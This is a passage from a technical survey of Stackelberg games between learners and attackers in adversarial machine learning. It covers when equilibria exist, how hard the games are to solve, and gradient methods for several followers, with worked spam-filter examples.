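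With a = 0, 2 and 5 for the three services and B = 6, some company always wants to move.

| Customers on each service | Move that helps a company | Its cost before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | First to second | 6 → 2 |
| 4, 1, 0 | First to second | 6 → 4 |
| 3, 2, 0 | First to third | 6 → 5 |
| 2, 2, 1 | Second to first | 7 → 6 |
| 3, 1, 1 | Third to second | 5 → 4 |

The moves in the last three rows form a cycle. Every arrangement not in the table has more customers on a more expensive service than on a cheaper one, and someone there gains by moving.

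The arrangement 2, 2, 1 comes closest to an equilibrium, since no company can cut its cost by more than a seventh. Harks and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has an arrangement in which no player can cut its cost by more than about 16.5% (a factor of 1.1974). Their algorithm adds players one at a time and lets dissatisfied players move before adding the next.

The cycle explains where this number comes from. Suppose the first service has a = 0, the others have a₂ and a₃, and players move only if they can reduce their cost by more than a factor α. The cycle then requires

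a₃ > 2αa₂,  B > αa₃  and  2a₂ + B/2 > αB.

The first two conditions give 2a₂ < B/α², so the third can hold only if 1/α² + ½ > α, which fails once α reaches 1.1974. Harks and colleagues also found a game, again with five players and three services, in which no smaller factor works. With at most four players or two services, an exact equilibrium always exists.

### Agreeing to keep forecasts true

Defenders may have no equilibrium even when the attacker always has a single best response that varies continuously with their choices. Kulkarni and Shanbhag adapt an example by Pang and Fukushima in which two leaders choose x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the follower's only best response is y = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). The first leader minimises ½x₁ + y, and the second minimises −½x₂ − y.

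The first leader's best choice is always 1 − x₂. The second leader's is 0 if x₁ is below ½, 1 if x₁ is above ½, and either 0 or 1 if x₁ is exactly ½. No pair of choices satisfies both rules. Both leaders' costs are continuous, but the second leader's cost is not convex, so its best choice jumps from one end of the range to the other.

Kulkarni and Shanbhag address this with a shared constraint. Each leader forecasts the follower's response and may make only moves that keep every leader's forecast correct. The choices x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, with a forecast of y = 0, are then an equilibrium. Switching to x₂ = 0 would lower the second leader's cost from −½ to −1, but the constraint forbids it because y would rise to 1 and make the first leader's forecast wrong. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the leaders' costs have a potential function that reaches a minimum over the permitted choices.

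The restriction is so strong that it also makes some poor outcomes equilibria. In this example, every pair with x₁ + x₂ below 1 is an equilibrium, because any change by either leader changes y, which the restriction forbids. If both choose 0, the first leader's loss is 1, and it cannot switch to 1 to reduce that loss to ½. Independent defenders would need a contract or a regulator to hold them to such a rule.

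Shared constraints do not settle disagreements about ties either, because when two targets tie, a forecast of an attack on either is correct. Defenders could also agree on a common forecast. In the two-defender example with k = 1.2, if they forecast an attack on the first target and both must keep that forecast correct, the only equilibrium is no coverage. The total cost is 1, the lowest possible, but the first defender bears all of it and must promise not to divert the attacker to its neighbour.

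### Correlated choices

Yu, Xu and Chen (2022), in *Learning Correlated Stackelberg Equilibrium in General-Sum Multi-Leader-Single-Follower Games*, propose a solution that relies on chance. Imagine a device that draws a combination of choices a = (a₁, …, aₙ) at random and tells each leader only its own part. The follower sees what the leaders actually do and plays its best response b(a). The distribution is an approximate correlated Stackelberg equilibrium if, for every leader i and every rule s for replacing a recommended choice with another,

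E[Lᵢ(a, b(a))] ≤ E[Lᵢ(a′, b(a′))] + ε,

where a′ is a with aᵢ replaced by s(aᵢ).

Instead of using a real device, the leaders can play the game repeatedly and shift towards choices that would have served them better in earlier rounds. Yu and colleagues proved that with suitable learning rules, the distribution of joint choices over all rounds approaches such an equilibrium, even if each leader knows only its own losses and how the follower responds. In the simplest setting, ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

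The proof assumes that each leader has finitely many choices and that the follower always has a single best response. It also depends on the attacker seeing the choice each leader has drawn. In most security games, the attacker sees only the probabilities.

The two-defender example with k = 1.2 shows why this matters. Suppose each defender draws its coverage at random from the range 0 to 5/6, with a probability of 0.2c/(1 − c) that the draw is below c. A defender with coverage c then expects to pay

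1.2c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.2c/(1 − c)) = 1.

Every coverage in the range gives a defender the same expected loss, and any higher coverage gives a larger one, so this is an equilibrium even though the two draws are independent. The average coverage is about 0.64, and each defender's expected loss is twice what it would be if neither had any coverage. If the attacker saw only each defender's average coverage, a defender could again divert the attacker by raising its own average slightly, and the race would resume.

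Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, in *Computing Correlated Strategies to Commit to with Multiple Leaders*, require a more explicit agreement. The leaders commit to a joint random plan, but any of them can opt out and become a follower. The plan specifies what happens after every possible sequence of departures. Two of the three versions of this equilibrium always exist, because a plan that keeps using the same ordinary correlated equilibrium gives nobody a reason to leave. The strictest version also requires that, after any departures, the remaining leaders have no other stable plan that is better for some of them and worse for none, and it may not exist. This approach suits an alliance with formal rules better than competing companies.

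### From targets to models

*Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) studies a problem closer to machine learning. Spear-phishing is email fraud aimed at chosen individuals. Each user sets a threshold, and a filter blocks messages whose maliciousness score exceeds it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail. The attacker targets users who offer a good chance of success and valuable access.

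An equilibrium always exists when everyone moves at once, but may not exist when the users lead. In both cases, any equilibrium is unique and is also best for the users as a group, so defenders who act separately don't necessarily over-protect. But each user here only chooses one number for an existing filter, while a learner chooses a whole model.

Whether the finite-target results apply to learners depends partly on how sharply the attacker reacts. In the regression game, where the approximate version has a unique equilibrium, the attacker never has to choose between learners. An attacker who does choose may still react gradually, for example because it cannot measure exactly how good each filter is. Suppose the attacker in the two-defender example picks the first target with probability ½ + s(c₂ − c₁), kept between 0 and 1. Setting the derivative of each defender's cost to zero gives a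 coverage of

c = 1 − (k − ½)/s.

With k = 1.2 and s = 1, both defenders choose 0.3 and each has a loss of 0.71. With s = 2, they choose 0.65 and each has a loss of 0.955. Once s exceeds about 2.45, this equilibrium disappears, because either defender would do better by giving up its coverage. Email providers may have a stable outcome against spammers who respond slowly or inaccurately, but not against spammers who quickly find the weakest filter.

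A gradual response does not guarantee an equilibrium for neural networks, because their cost functions are generally not convex. Pang and Fukushima's example shows that nonconvexity alone can rule out an equilibrium. Changing a network to resist one attack may also affect its resistance to others, much as moving a patrol that covers several targets affects all of them. Song and colleagues' remedy lets a defender reduce its coverage of one target without affecting the rest, but it may be hard to adjust a network that selectively.

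Learners can restore an equilibrium by choosing at random from finite lists of trained models, provided the attacker responds to the drawn models by a fixed rule. The game among the learners is then finite, so it has a mixed Nash equilibrium. If the attacker instead responds to the learners' probabilities, as in the Bayesian games with one learner, an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed, because a small change in one learner's mixture can make the attacker switch to another learner.

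## How hard these games are to solve exactly

If a learner picks at random from a finite list of trained models and each attacker has a finite list of attacks, the game can be written as a payoff table. Finding the learner's best commitment can still take far too long, because many versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

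The table gives the main results for one learner who commits to a mixture of models. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the full payoff table.

| Attackers | Further assumptions | Finding the best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| One, known type | Optimistic or pessimistic | Polynomial |
| One, unknown type | Any number of models | NP-hard |
| One or more, unknown types | Fixed number of models, attackers do not affect one another, optimistic | Polynomial |
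| Two or more, in a pure Nash equilibrium | Optimistic | Polynomial |
| Two, in a pure Nash equilibrium | Pessimistic | NP-hard |
| Three or more, in a pure Nash equilibrium | Pessimistic | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Two or more, in a mixed Nash equilibrium | Optimistic or pessimistic | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Two or more, moving one after another | Optimistic | NP-hard |
| Two or more, following correlated recommendations | Learner chooses the recommendations | Polynomial |

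"Even to approximate" means that a method that always guaranteed just 1% of the best possible payoff would already solve an NP-hard problem.

### One attacker of known type

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, solved this case with one linear program for each attack. Let Rᵢⱼ and Gᵢⱼ be the learner's and the attacker's payoffs when model i meets attack j. The program for attack j looks only at mixtures x to which attack j is a best response:

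maximise over x:  Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ xᵢ

subject to:  Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ xᵢ ≥ Σᵢ Gᵢₖ xᵢ for every other attack k

Σᵢ xᵢ = 1, with every xᵢ ≥ 0.

The learner solves all the programs and uses the mixture with the highest value. In the following game, each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Model B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose the learner uses A with probability q. If q is at least ½, attack 1 is a best response, and against it the learner gets 1 + q, which is at most 2. If q is at most ½, attack 2 is a best response, and against it the learner gets 3 + q, which is at most 3.5. The best commitment is therefore an even mixture. Model A does better than B against either attack, but a learner who always used A would face attack 1 and get only 2.

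A pessimistic learner can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 by using A slightly less than half the time. The general method for pessimistic learners needs a second linear program for each attack, to discard attacks that are best responses only when the attacker is indifferent.

Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merged the separate programs into one. Its unknowns are the probabilities pᵢⱼ that the learner draws model i and recommends attack j. For every pair of attacks j and k, it requires

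Σᵢ (Gᵢⱼ − Gᵢₖ) pᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

so that an attacker who receives recommendation j has no reason to use k instead. With one attacker, the recommendations gain the learner nothing, because the merged program's value is an average of payoffs that the separate programs could reach.

These methods assume that the attacker picks the option with the highest expected payoff from a short list. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) proves that if chance affects the payoffs and the players dislike risk, even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard to compute. *Responding to Promises* (2024) notes that no polynomial-time method is known for general games with even one follower who makes mistakes but chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

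The game can be even harder if the follower chooses a combination of items. *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who sets prices and a follower who then solves a problem such as filling a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. For more than 50 NP-complete follower problems, the leader's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Such problems probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. An attacker with a limited budget faces a similar choice when deciding which features to alter, but the theorem covers only pricing.

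### Why unknown types make the game hard

Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the attacker has several possible types. This follows from a link to independent set, an NP-hard puzzle about networks. In the puzzle, lines join some pairs of dots, and the task is to find k dots with no line between any two of them.

The learner has one model for each dot. The attacker has one type for each dot and one for each line, and all types are equally likely. A dot type gives up if the learner uses that dot's model with probability at least 1/k. A line type gives up if the models at its two ends have a combined probability of at most 1/k. The learner gets 1 if the attacker gives up and 0 otherwise.

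To deter k dot types, the learner must use k models with probability 1/k each. If a line joined the dots for two of these models, their combined probability would be 2/k and that line's type would attack. The learner can therefore deter k dot types and every line type only if the network has k dots with no lines between them.

Suppose one line joins dots 1 and 2, another joins dots 2 and 3, and k = 2. The learner can deter four of the five types by using models 1 and 3 half the time each. Adding a third line between dots 1 and 3 creates a sixth type and leaves no two dots unconnected, and the learner can still deter only four types.

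The networks that make the problem hard have many nodes, so the learner needs many models. Personnat and colleagues proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of models is fixed, even with several attackers, as long as the attackers do not affect one another. For example, if there are two attacks and the learner chooses between two models, using one of them with probability q, each type of each attacker switches attacks at most once as q rises from 0 to 1. Ten attackers with three types each therefore have at most 30 switching points, which divide the range of q into at most 31 intervals. Within each interval, the responses stay the same and the learner's payoff is linear, so one linear program finds the best q in that interval. Listing every combination of responses would give 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

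With L models, n attackers, K types and A attacks, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to nᴸKᴸA²ᴸ. However, if the attackers' types are correlated, the learner must specify a probability for each of the Kⁿ combinations of types, and the running time is polynomial only in the size of that list.

Information about the attacker can also help. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) considers a learner who sees signals that predict the follower's type. If the rule linking signals to types is easy to learn, the learner can find a good policy in polynomial time, although it may lose more while learning than a slower method would.

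### Several attackers in equilibrium

Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, studied attackers who play a pure Nash equilibrium among themselves. For each combination of attacks, an optimistic learner can solve a linear program to find its best mixed strategy for which no attacker would gain by switching. If two attackers have 20 attacks each, the learner solves 400 small programs.

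A pessimistic learner also has to rule out every equilibrium that would be worse for it. A combination of the followers' actions is an equilibrium if it meets a set of linear conditions. The learner can rule it out by breaking any one of them, but it must choose which one, and the number of possible choices multiplies with each combination it has to rule out. In principle, 400 combinations allow 2⁴⁰⁰ different sets of equilibria.

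The hardness proof for two attackers uses the same graph problem, again with one learner model per vertex. If both attackers target model k, each gets a payoff of xₖ, the probability that the learner uses that model. One attacker can always switch to an option with a small payoff c. Both attackers targeting model k is therefore an equilibrium exactly when xₖ is at least c, and the other payoffs rule out any other equilibrium.

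The learner gets 0 for drawing the targeted model, 1 for drawing a model with no line to the target, and a large loss for drawing a model with a line to the target. In an example with three models, the only line is between models 2 and 3, and c = 0.05.

| Learner | Use of models 1, 2, 3 | Payoff if attackers target model 1 | Payoff if they target model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 5%, 95%, 0% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
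| Pessimistic | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An optimistic leader only has to make one good equilibrium possible, while a pessimistic leader needs every equilibrium to be acceptable. The pessimistic leader does best by spreading its probability evenly over as many models as possible, with no two of them connected. With k such models its payoff is (k − 1)/k, which grows with k, so finding its best commitment means finding the largest set of models in which no two are connected.

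With three attackers, a different proof shows that even approximating the learner's best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard. It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "a is true, or b is false, or d is true", can all hold at once. The learner's mixture makes each variable true or false, depending on whether a certain model's probability is above or below a threshold. Every condition that fails creates an equilibrium in which the learner gets almost nothing. The learner's best guaranteed payoff is 1 if all the conditions can hold and close to 0 if they cannot, so a rough approximation would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

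Adjusting the solution to the easy optimistic game does not solve the pessimistic one. The 2017 conference version, *Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers*, gives an example. When the example's free parameter is 10, an optimistic learner mixes two models evenly and expects a payoff of 20, but the followers' choices that give 20 are an equilibrium only at exactly that mixture. At nearby mixtures the learner gets about 5.5, while the pessimistic commitment, which uses a single model, guarantees 10.

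A drawback of considering only pure equilibria is that some commitments leave the attackers without one. This is rarely a problem in large games with random payoffs. After any one pure commitment, the attackers have a pure equilibrium with a probability of about 63%. If the defender has ten models to choose from, the probability that at least one leads to a pure equilibrium is above 99.99%.

The optimistic case also becomes hard if the attackers may randomise. The learner can no longer list the possible outcomes, and the programs are no longer linear because the equilibrium conditions multiply one player's probabilities by another's.

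Correlated recommendations make the problem easy again, because Conitzer and Korzhyk's single program extends to several followers, with one recommendation for each, and stays linear. Attackers may not want to take part in such a scheme, but the program's value is still an upper bound on how well a learner can do against attackers in a Nash equilibrium, since every such equilibrium is also a possible set of recommendations. If the followers move one after another, the problem is NP-hard, as *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) notes in its survey of earlier results.

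The "polynomial" results in the table are less helpful when there are many attackers, because the payoff table becomes huge. A learner and ten attackers with five choices each have 5¹¹ joint choices, or about 49 million. If payoffs are sums over pairs of players, 2,750 numbers describe the game, but checking every combination of attacks still requires solving almost 10 million linear programs. De Nittis and colleagues showed that general pairwise games are harder than those in which the attackers do not affect one another, even when all players use pure strategies.

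### Several learners

With several learners, an equilibrium may not exist, so deciding whether there is one becomes a problem in itself.

| Learners | Assumptions | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each with its own follower | Linear follower problems, bounded choices, optimistic | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Two, each with its own follower | As above, but at least one learner's choices are unbounded | Decide whether a mixed equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
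| Several, with common followers | Relaxed version with convex constraints | Find an approximate solution | PPAD-complete |
| Several, with a joint random plan | A related subproblem is polynomial | Find the best plan that no learner wants to leave | Polynomial |
| Several, with a joint random plan | The plan must also be stable after any departures | Find the best plan | Intractable |

*When Nash Meets Stackelberg* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2019) shows that when learners have separate followers and all choices are bounded, a mixed equilibrium always exists. This is because each learner's possible outcomes, including its follower's response, form a finite number of pieces with flat sides. Only the corners of the combined shape matter, so each learner in effect has a finite list of strategies. Every problem in Σ₂ᵖ can be solved in ordinary exponential time, so the paper's hardness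 result does not imply a doubly exponential running time, although the paper states that it does.

This model suits regulators who each oversee their own companies. It does not cover a spammer who chooses among several email providers, because in it one learner's followers cannot affect another learner.

Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, study games in which leaders can share followers. They relax the learners' constraints so that a solution must exist, then prove that finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, for which no polynomial-time method is known. A solution to the relaxed game may not be an equilibrium of the original.

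The last two rows use the joint plans of Castiglioni and colleagues, in which a learner who leaves the plan becomes a follower. Finding some plan that remains stable after departures takes polynomial time, but finding the best such plan is intractable.

### What exact solvers can handle

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many games are much easier. Coniglio and colleagues solved pessimistic games with a branch-and-bound method. It first considers only a few of the attackers' possible equilibria and finds the learner's best mixture. If the attackers have a worse equilibrium at that mixture, the method splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether that combination of attacks is an equilibrium. It discards any case that cannot beat the best solution found so far.

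The tests used 30 random games of each size, with one processor thread and a limit of one hour per game. Every player had the same number of choices. The table gives average times, and the share of games solved where that was below 100%.

| Choices per player | Two attackers | Three attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 s | 17 s | 137 s |
| 8 | 5 s | 126 s | 2,953 s (53%) |
| 10 | 7 s | 955 s | 3,461 s (13%) |
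| 12 | 15 s | 2,784 s (60%) | None solved |
| 14 | 20 s | None solved | None solved |
| 20 | 222 s | – | – |
| 30 | 2,687 s (47%) | – | – |
| 40 | None solved | – | – |

A game with two attackers and 20 choices has up to 2⁴⁰⁰ sets of equilibria to consider, yet the method solved such games in under four minutes on average. A general-purpose solver used the full one-hour limit even on games with four choices. But adding a third attacker to a game with ten choices made the method over 100 times slower.

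Random games may also be unusually favorable to the learner. With two attackers and up to 25 choices, the learner's best guaranteed payoff averaged 96 on a scale from 1 to 100. These running times may not apply to security games, where the players' interests conflict more.

Neural networks do not fit these finite models, because the programs need a separate variable for every network the learner could choose. Even if each of a network's million weights could take only two values, the number of possible networks would have more than 300,000 digits. The weights can't replace the probabilities as variables in a linear program, because a network's loss is not a linear function of its weights. The attacker also has many choices, since making each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image slightly lighter or darker gives 2⁷⁸⁴ possible attacks.

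A learner that shortlists ten trained networks and fifty attacks can solve the resulting game almost instantly, but the answer is only as good as the shortlist, as in the nested game. Exact solutions over a continuous range of models exist for special cases such as the least-squares games. For larger continuous games, Niu and colleagues instead look for points where small changes to the learner's choice bring almost no improvement. How quickly any method could find such points is still an open question.

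## Gradient methods for larger games

A learner that trains a neural network cannot list all the networks it could choose, but it can improve one network by gradient descent, the standard training method. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In a Stackelberg game, the learner must also work out how each step will change the attacks.

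### The leader's gradient

Suppose the followers have exactly one equilibrium, y*(x), for each choice x of the leader. If f is the leader's cost, the leader minimises F(x) = f(x, y*(x)). By the chain rule,

dF/dx = ∂f/∂x + Σⱼ (∂f/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ*/dx).

The first term is the direct effect of changing x while the followers stand still. The sum is the indirect effect through their responses.

The followers' optimality conditions give the sensitivities dyⱼ*/dx. Unless a follower is at a limit of its permitted choices, its marginal cost is zero in equilibrium, so V(x, y*(x)) = 0. This holds for every x, so the derivative with respect to x is also zero:

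H_x + H_y (dy*/dx) = 0, and therefore dy*/dx = −H_y⁻¹H_x.

The matrix H_x describes how each follower's marginal cost changes with the leader's choice, and H_y describes how it changes with each follower's choice. Strong monotonicity guarantees that H_y has an inverse.

In the game with two spammers, the marginal costs are y₁ + a·y₂ − x and y₂ + a·y₁ − x, so H_y has rows (1, a) and (a, 1), and H_x is (−1, −1). The formula gives each spammer a sensitivity of 1/(1 + a), which is 2/3 for a = 0.5. A provider that ignored the interaction between the spammers would use a sensitivity of 1.

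The provider's loss is the damage minus the value of openness, y₁² + y₂² − x. The provider observes the true volumes, which are 2x/3 each at a = 0.5. The table shows where descent stops when the provider uses different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity used | Slope of the cost | Openness at which descent stops | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (spammers never react) | −1 | Never stops | Falls without limit |
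| 1 (spammers react independently) | 8x/3 − 1 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 (correct) | 16x/9 − 1 | 0.5625 | 0.281 |

At a = 1, both rows of H_y are (1, 1), so the matrix has no inverse. The optimality conditions then require only that the two sensitivities add up to 1. Any split with y₁ + y₂ = x is an equilibrium, so the provider's choice determines the total volume but not each sender's share.

Adversarial training doesn't need the indirect term. Its attacker maximises the learner's loss, so at the attacker's best response no small permitted change in the attack could raise that loss. Developers can therefore treat each attack as fixed while they update the network. This shortcut fails when the attacker maximises something other than the learner's loss.

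### Ways to compute the indirect term

Implicit differentiation uses the formula directly. The leader finds the followers' equilibrium and then solves a linear system with H_y. If two attackers each alter 1,000 MNIST images, they control 1,568,000 pixel values, and H_y has almost 2.5 trillion entries. Iterative solvers can avoid storing H_y, but they still need to compute products of second derivatives with vectors, and they need many more of these products when H_y is nearly singular.

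Unrolling differentiates through the steps by which the followers reach their equilibrium. Suppose each follower repeatedly takes a step of size η that reduces its own cost. The followers' choices and their sensitivities s then change together:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ηV(x, yₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − η(H_x + H_y sₜ).

In the spam game with a = 0.5, η = 0.5 and both volumes starting at zero, the sensitivity approaches 2/3 within a few steps. The next table shows the results for a provider that stops the simulation early and optimises against the unfinished attack.

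| Simulated steps | Sensitivity | Openness chosen | Net benefit expected | Net benefit against real spammers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.581 | 0.290 | 0.281 |
| Until convergence | 0.667 | 0.5625 | 0.281 | 0.281 |

Unrolling gives an answer even at a = 1, where it computes both sensitivities as ½. But the equilibrium it reaches depends on the starting point. A simulated spammer that starts ahead of the other stays ahead by the same amount, and the provider has no reason to think that real spammers start where its simulation does.

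Naveiro and Ríos Insua's *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* compares two ways of unrolling when there is one attacker. The backward method runs the attacker's T steps, stores every intermediate attack, and then works back through them to compute the leader's gradient. The forward method updates the sensitivities alongside the attack, as in the formulas above, and can discard old attacks. Let τ be the time to evaluate the players' payoffs once, σ the memory for one attack, and m the number of values the attacker controls. By their count, the backward method needs time proportional to Tτ and memory proportional to Tσ, while the forward method needs time proportional to mTτ and memory proportional to σ. In a test where both players chose vectors of the same length, the forward method's running time grew in proportion to that length, while the backward method's barely changed.

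They then trained a regression with 11 weights on white wine data, against an attacker who could alter 11 features of each of 3,263 wines, or 35,893 values in all. The backward method took 131.6 seconds on average, with 100 attack steps per learner step. Runs from 20 random starting points all converged within 150 learner steps.

Naveiro and Ríos Insua ruled out the forward method as impractical, but they overestimated its running time and underestimated its memory use. The method needs one product with the second-derivative matrix for each of the leader's variables, not for each of the attacker's, so it would take perhaps 11 times as long as the backward method. It must also store a sensitivity for every pair of leader and attacker variables. That is about 395,000 numbers, still far fewer than the 3.6 million in 100 saved attacks. Of the two methods, only the backward one is realistic for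 a network with millions of weights.

Penalty methods need only first derivatives. They solve the followers' game twice, once as it is and once with the followers nudged slightly towards what the leader prefers. The difference between the two solutions, divided by the size of the nudge, gives the indirect term. Both solutions must be very accurate, because the division magnifies errors. With a nudge of 0.01, an error of 0.001 in a spammer's volume becomes an error of 0.1 in the slope.

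| Method | Work for one leader step | Memory | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | Solve the followers' game, then a linear system with second derivatives | Up to N² numbers for N follower variables | Followers are exactly in equilibrium, and H_y has an inverse |
| Backward unrolling | T follower steps, then T steps back | T copies of the followers' choices | The simulated steps end close to the real response |
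| Forward unrolling | T follower steps that also update every sensitivity | One number for each pair of leader and follower variables | The same |
| First-order penalty | Solve two games with first derivatives | A few copies of the followers' choices | Strong monotonicity, at least near the equilibrium |

### A penalty method for several followers

Niu and colleagues proposed the first penalty method for several followers. They begin by writing the leader's problem as a single problem with constraints:

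minimise over x and y:  f(x, y)

subject to:  gᵢ(x, yᵢ, y*₋ᵢ(x)) ≤ gᵢ(x, y*(x)) for every follower i.

Each constraint requires yᵢ to be as good for follower i as its equilibrium choice, given that the others play their equilibrium choices. Only the equilibrium itself meets all of them. The next step replaces the constraints with a penalty λ for violating them, which gives the Lagrangian

L(x, y) = f(x, y) + λ Σᵢ [gᵢ(x, yᵢ, y*₋ᵢ(x)) − gᵢ(x, y*(x))].

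When λ is large, the y that minimises L is at most a constant divided by λ away from the equilibrium. It is shifted in the direction that lowers the leader's cost.

The algorithm alternates between two inner loops. One takes gradient steps in the followers' game to find an approximate equilibrium z. The other minimises L over y, with z in place of y*. The leader then takes one step along

∂f/∂x + λ Σᵢ [∂gᵢ/∂x at (x, yᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − ∂gᵢ/∂x at (x, z)],

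and λ increases before the next round.

The theorem guarantees an ε-stationary point, where the slope of the leader's cost is at most ε, after O(k²ε^(−6−α)) gradient evaluations, where k is the number of followers and α can be any small positive number. It assumes that the followers' game is strongly monotone, that each follower's cost is jointly strongly convex in x and that follower's own choice, and that the costs and their derivatives change smoothly and within fixed limits.

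Doubling the number of followers multiplies the bound by 4. Halving ε multiplies it by 2^(6+α), slightly more than 64, because the leader needs 4 times as many steps and solving the followers' game accurately enough takes about 16 times as long in the late steps. A tenfold improvement in accuracy multiplies the bound by more than a million. Niu and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how close actual running times come to this bound.

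The leader's step also mistakenly omits the effect of x on the other followers' equilibrium choices, although the paper's own analysis of L includes it. In the spam game, the step is −1 + 2y₁ + 2y₂ for every λ, which implies a sensitivity of 1 instead of 2/3. As λ grows, the provider settles at an openness of 0.375, where the true slope is −1/3, not zero. Adding x² to each spammer's cost makes the example meet the theorem's assumptions without changing either spammer's behaviour or the leader's step. The theorem is therefore false for followers who affect one another.

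### A corrected method

A year later, two of the same researchers and their colleagues stated in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) that the 2025 method applies only when followers do not interact. Their new method adds δf, a small multiple of the leader's cost, to every follower's cost and lets all the followers readjust together. In the spam game with a = 0.5, each spammer then sends x/(1.5 + 2δ). The drop in total volume divided by δ estimates the indirect term. For δ = 0.01 the estimate is 1.754x, close to the correct 16x/9 ≈ 1.778x.

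This works only if H_y is symmetric, meaning that any two followers affect each other's marginal costs equally, because the method uses H_y where the correct formula has its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged). Suppose spammer 2's mail helps the filter catch spammer 1 but not the reverse, with marginal costs of y₁ + 0.5y₂ − x for spammer 1 and y₂ − x for spammer 2. Spammer 1 then sends x/2 and spammer 2 sends x. The true slope is 2.5x − 1, so the best openness is 0.4, but the method computes 2x − 1 and stops at 0.5.

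For such games, Ho and colleagues construct an artificial second game whose matrix is approximately the transpose of the original's. They build its costs from small differences in the followers' original costs, so they still need no second derivatives. In the one-sided example, this gives the correct slope. The artificial game is strongly monotone only near the true equilibrium, but they prove that its solution stays within that region if δ is small enough.

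| Method | Twice as many followers | ε halved | ε divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues (no interaction) | × 4 | More than × 64 | More than × 1,000,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, symmetric | × 2 | × 4 | × 100 |
| Ho and colleagues, general | × 4 | Slightly more than × 4 | Slightly more than × 100 |

Most of the improvement comes from a better estimate of how many steps the inner loops need. In a strongly monotone game, each gradient step can shrink the distance to equilibrium by a fixed fraction, so high accuracy takes few extra steps. Niu and colleagues used a slower rate that holds for monotone games in general.

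### Experiments with several followers

In *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, Wang and colleagues tested implicit differentiation on three games. They extended the formula to followers whose choices have limits by including those limits in the optimality conditions they differentiated for each follower. In every game, the leader also faced a constraint that depended on the followers' equilibrium, such as a subsidy budget.

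| Game | Followers | Leader's variables | Random instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for combinations of actions | 3 players with 10 actions each | 3,000 | 30 |
| Payments to defenders who patrol targets | 5 defenders with 50 targets each | 250 | 100 |
| Cyber insurance plans | 10 customers | 20 | 30 |

The gradient method took 5,000 steps in about an hour and achieved the best result for the leader in all three games, with only small violations of the constraints. General-purpose optimisers that estimate gradients from trial evaluations barely improved on paying nothing in the first two games. With 3,000 variables, each of their steps requires computing thousands of extra equilibria. Another method, which writes the followers' optimality conditions as constraints, could not solve the resulting problem within a day.

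The second and third games can have several equilibria. Wang and colleagues sample one and follow its gradient, which is correct on average if the equilibria are isolated and small changes by the leader don't alter their probabilities. In the spam game at a = 2, the best openness for three equally likely equilibria is 0.675. The slope there is −0.7 if the spammers split the work and 0.35 if either sends everything. The average over the three equilibria is zero, so the leader has no reason to move, although a step based on any single sample would move it. When H_y has no inverse, Wang and colleagues only conjecture that an approximate solution of the linear system is good enough.

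Ho and colleagues tested their method on auctions in which neural networks represented both the auction rules and the strategies of the bidders, who were the followers. With two bidders and one item, the learned auctions earned 0.404 and 0.435, compared with theoretical maximums of 0.417 and 0.453. The method converged faster than one that used exact second derivatives. The experiments show that the gradients can be computed for several followers, but they don't test how well a defence would work, because none of the followers attacks a machine learning model.

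### What fails for neural networks

When attackers alter images to fool a network, their objectives have many local optima, so their game is not strongly monotone. H_y may have no inverse, and the best attack can jump when the network changes slightly. The sensitivity formula then cannot predict the new attack.

The attacks are also only approximately optimal. As the unrolling example shows, a learner that simulates weak attacks overestimates how well its model will perform. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) shows that a leader takes biased steps if it uses the follower's current choice instead of its best response, and that the bias shrinks as the follower improves. A common remedy is to update both players at once but let the follower take much larger steps, so that it stays close to its best response. However, the 2026 result assumes that the follower's objective is strongly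 convex. This is plausible when the follower is the last layer of a network, as in that paper, but not when it is an attacker who faces the whole network.

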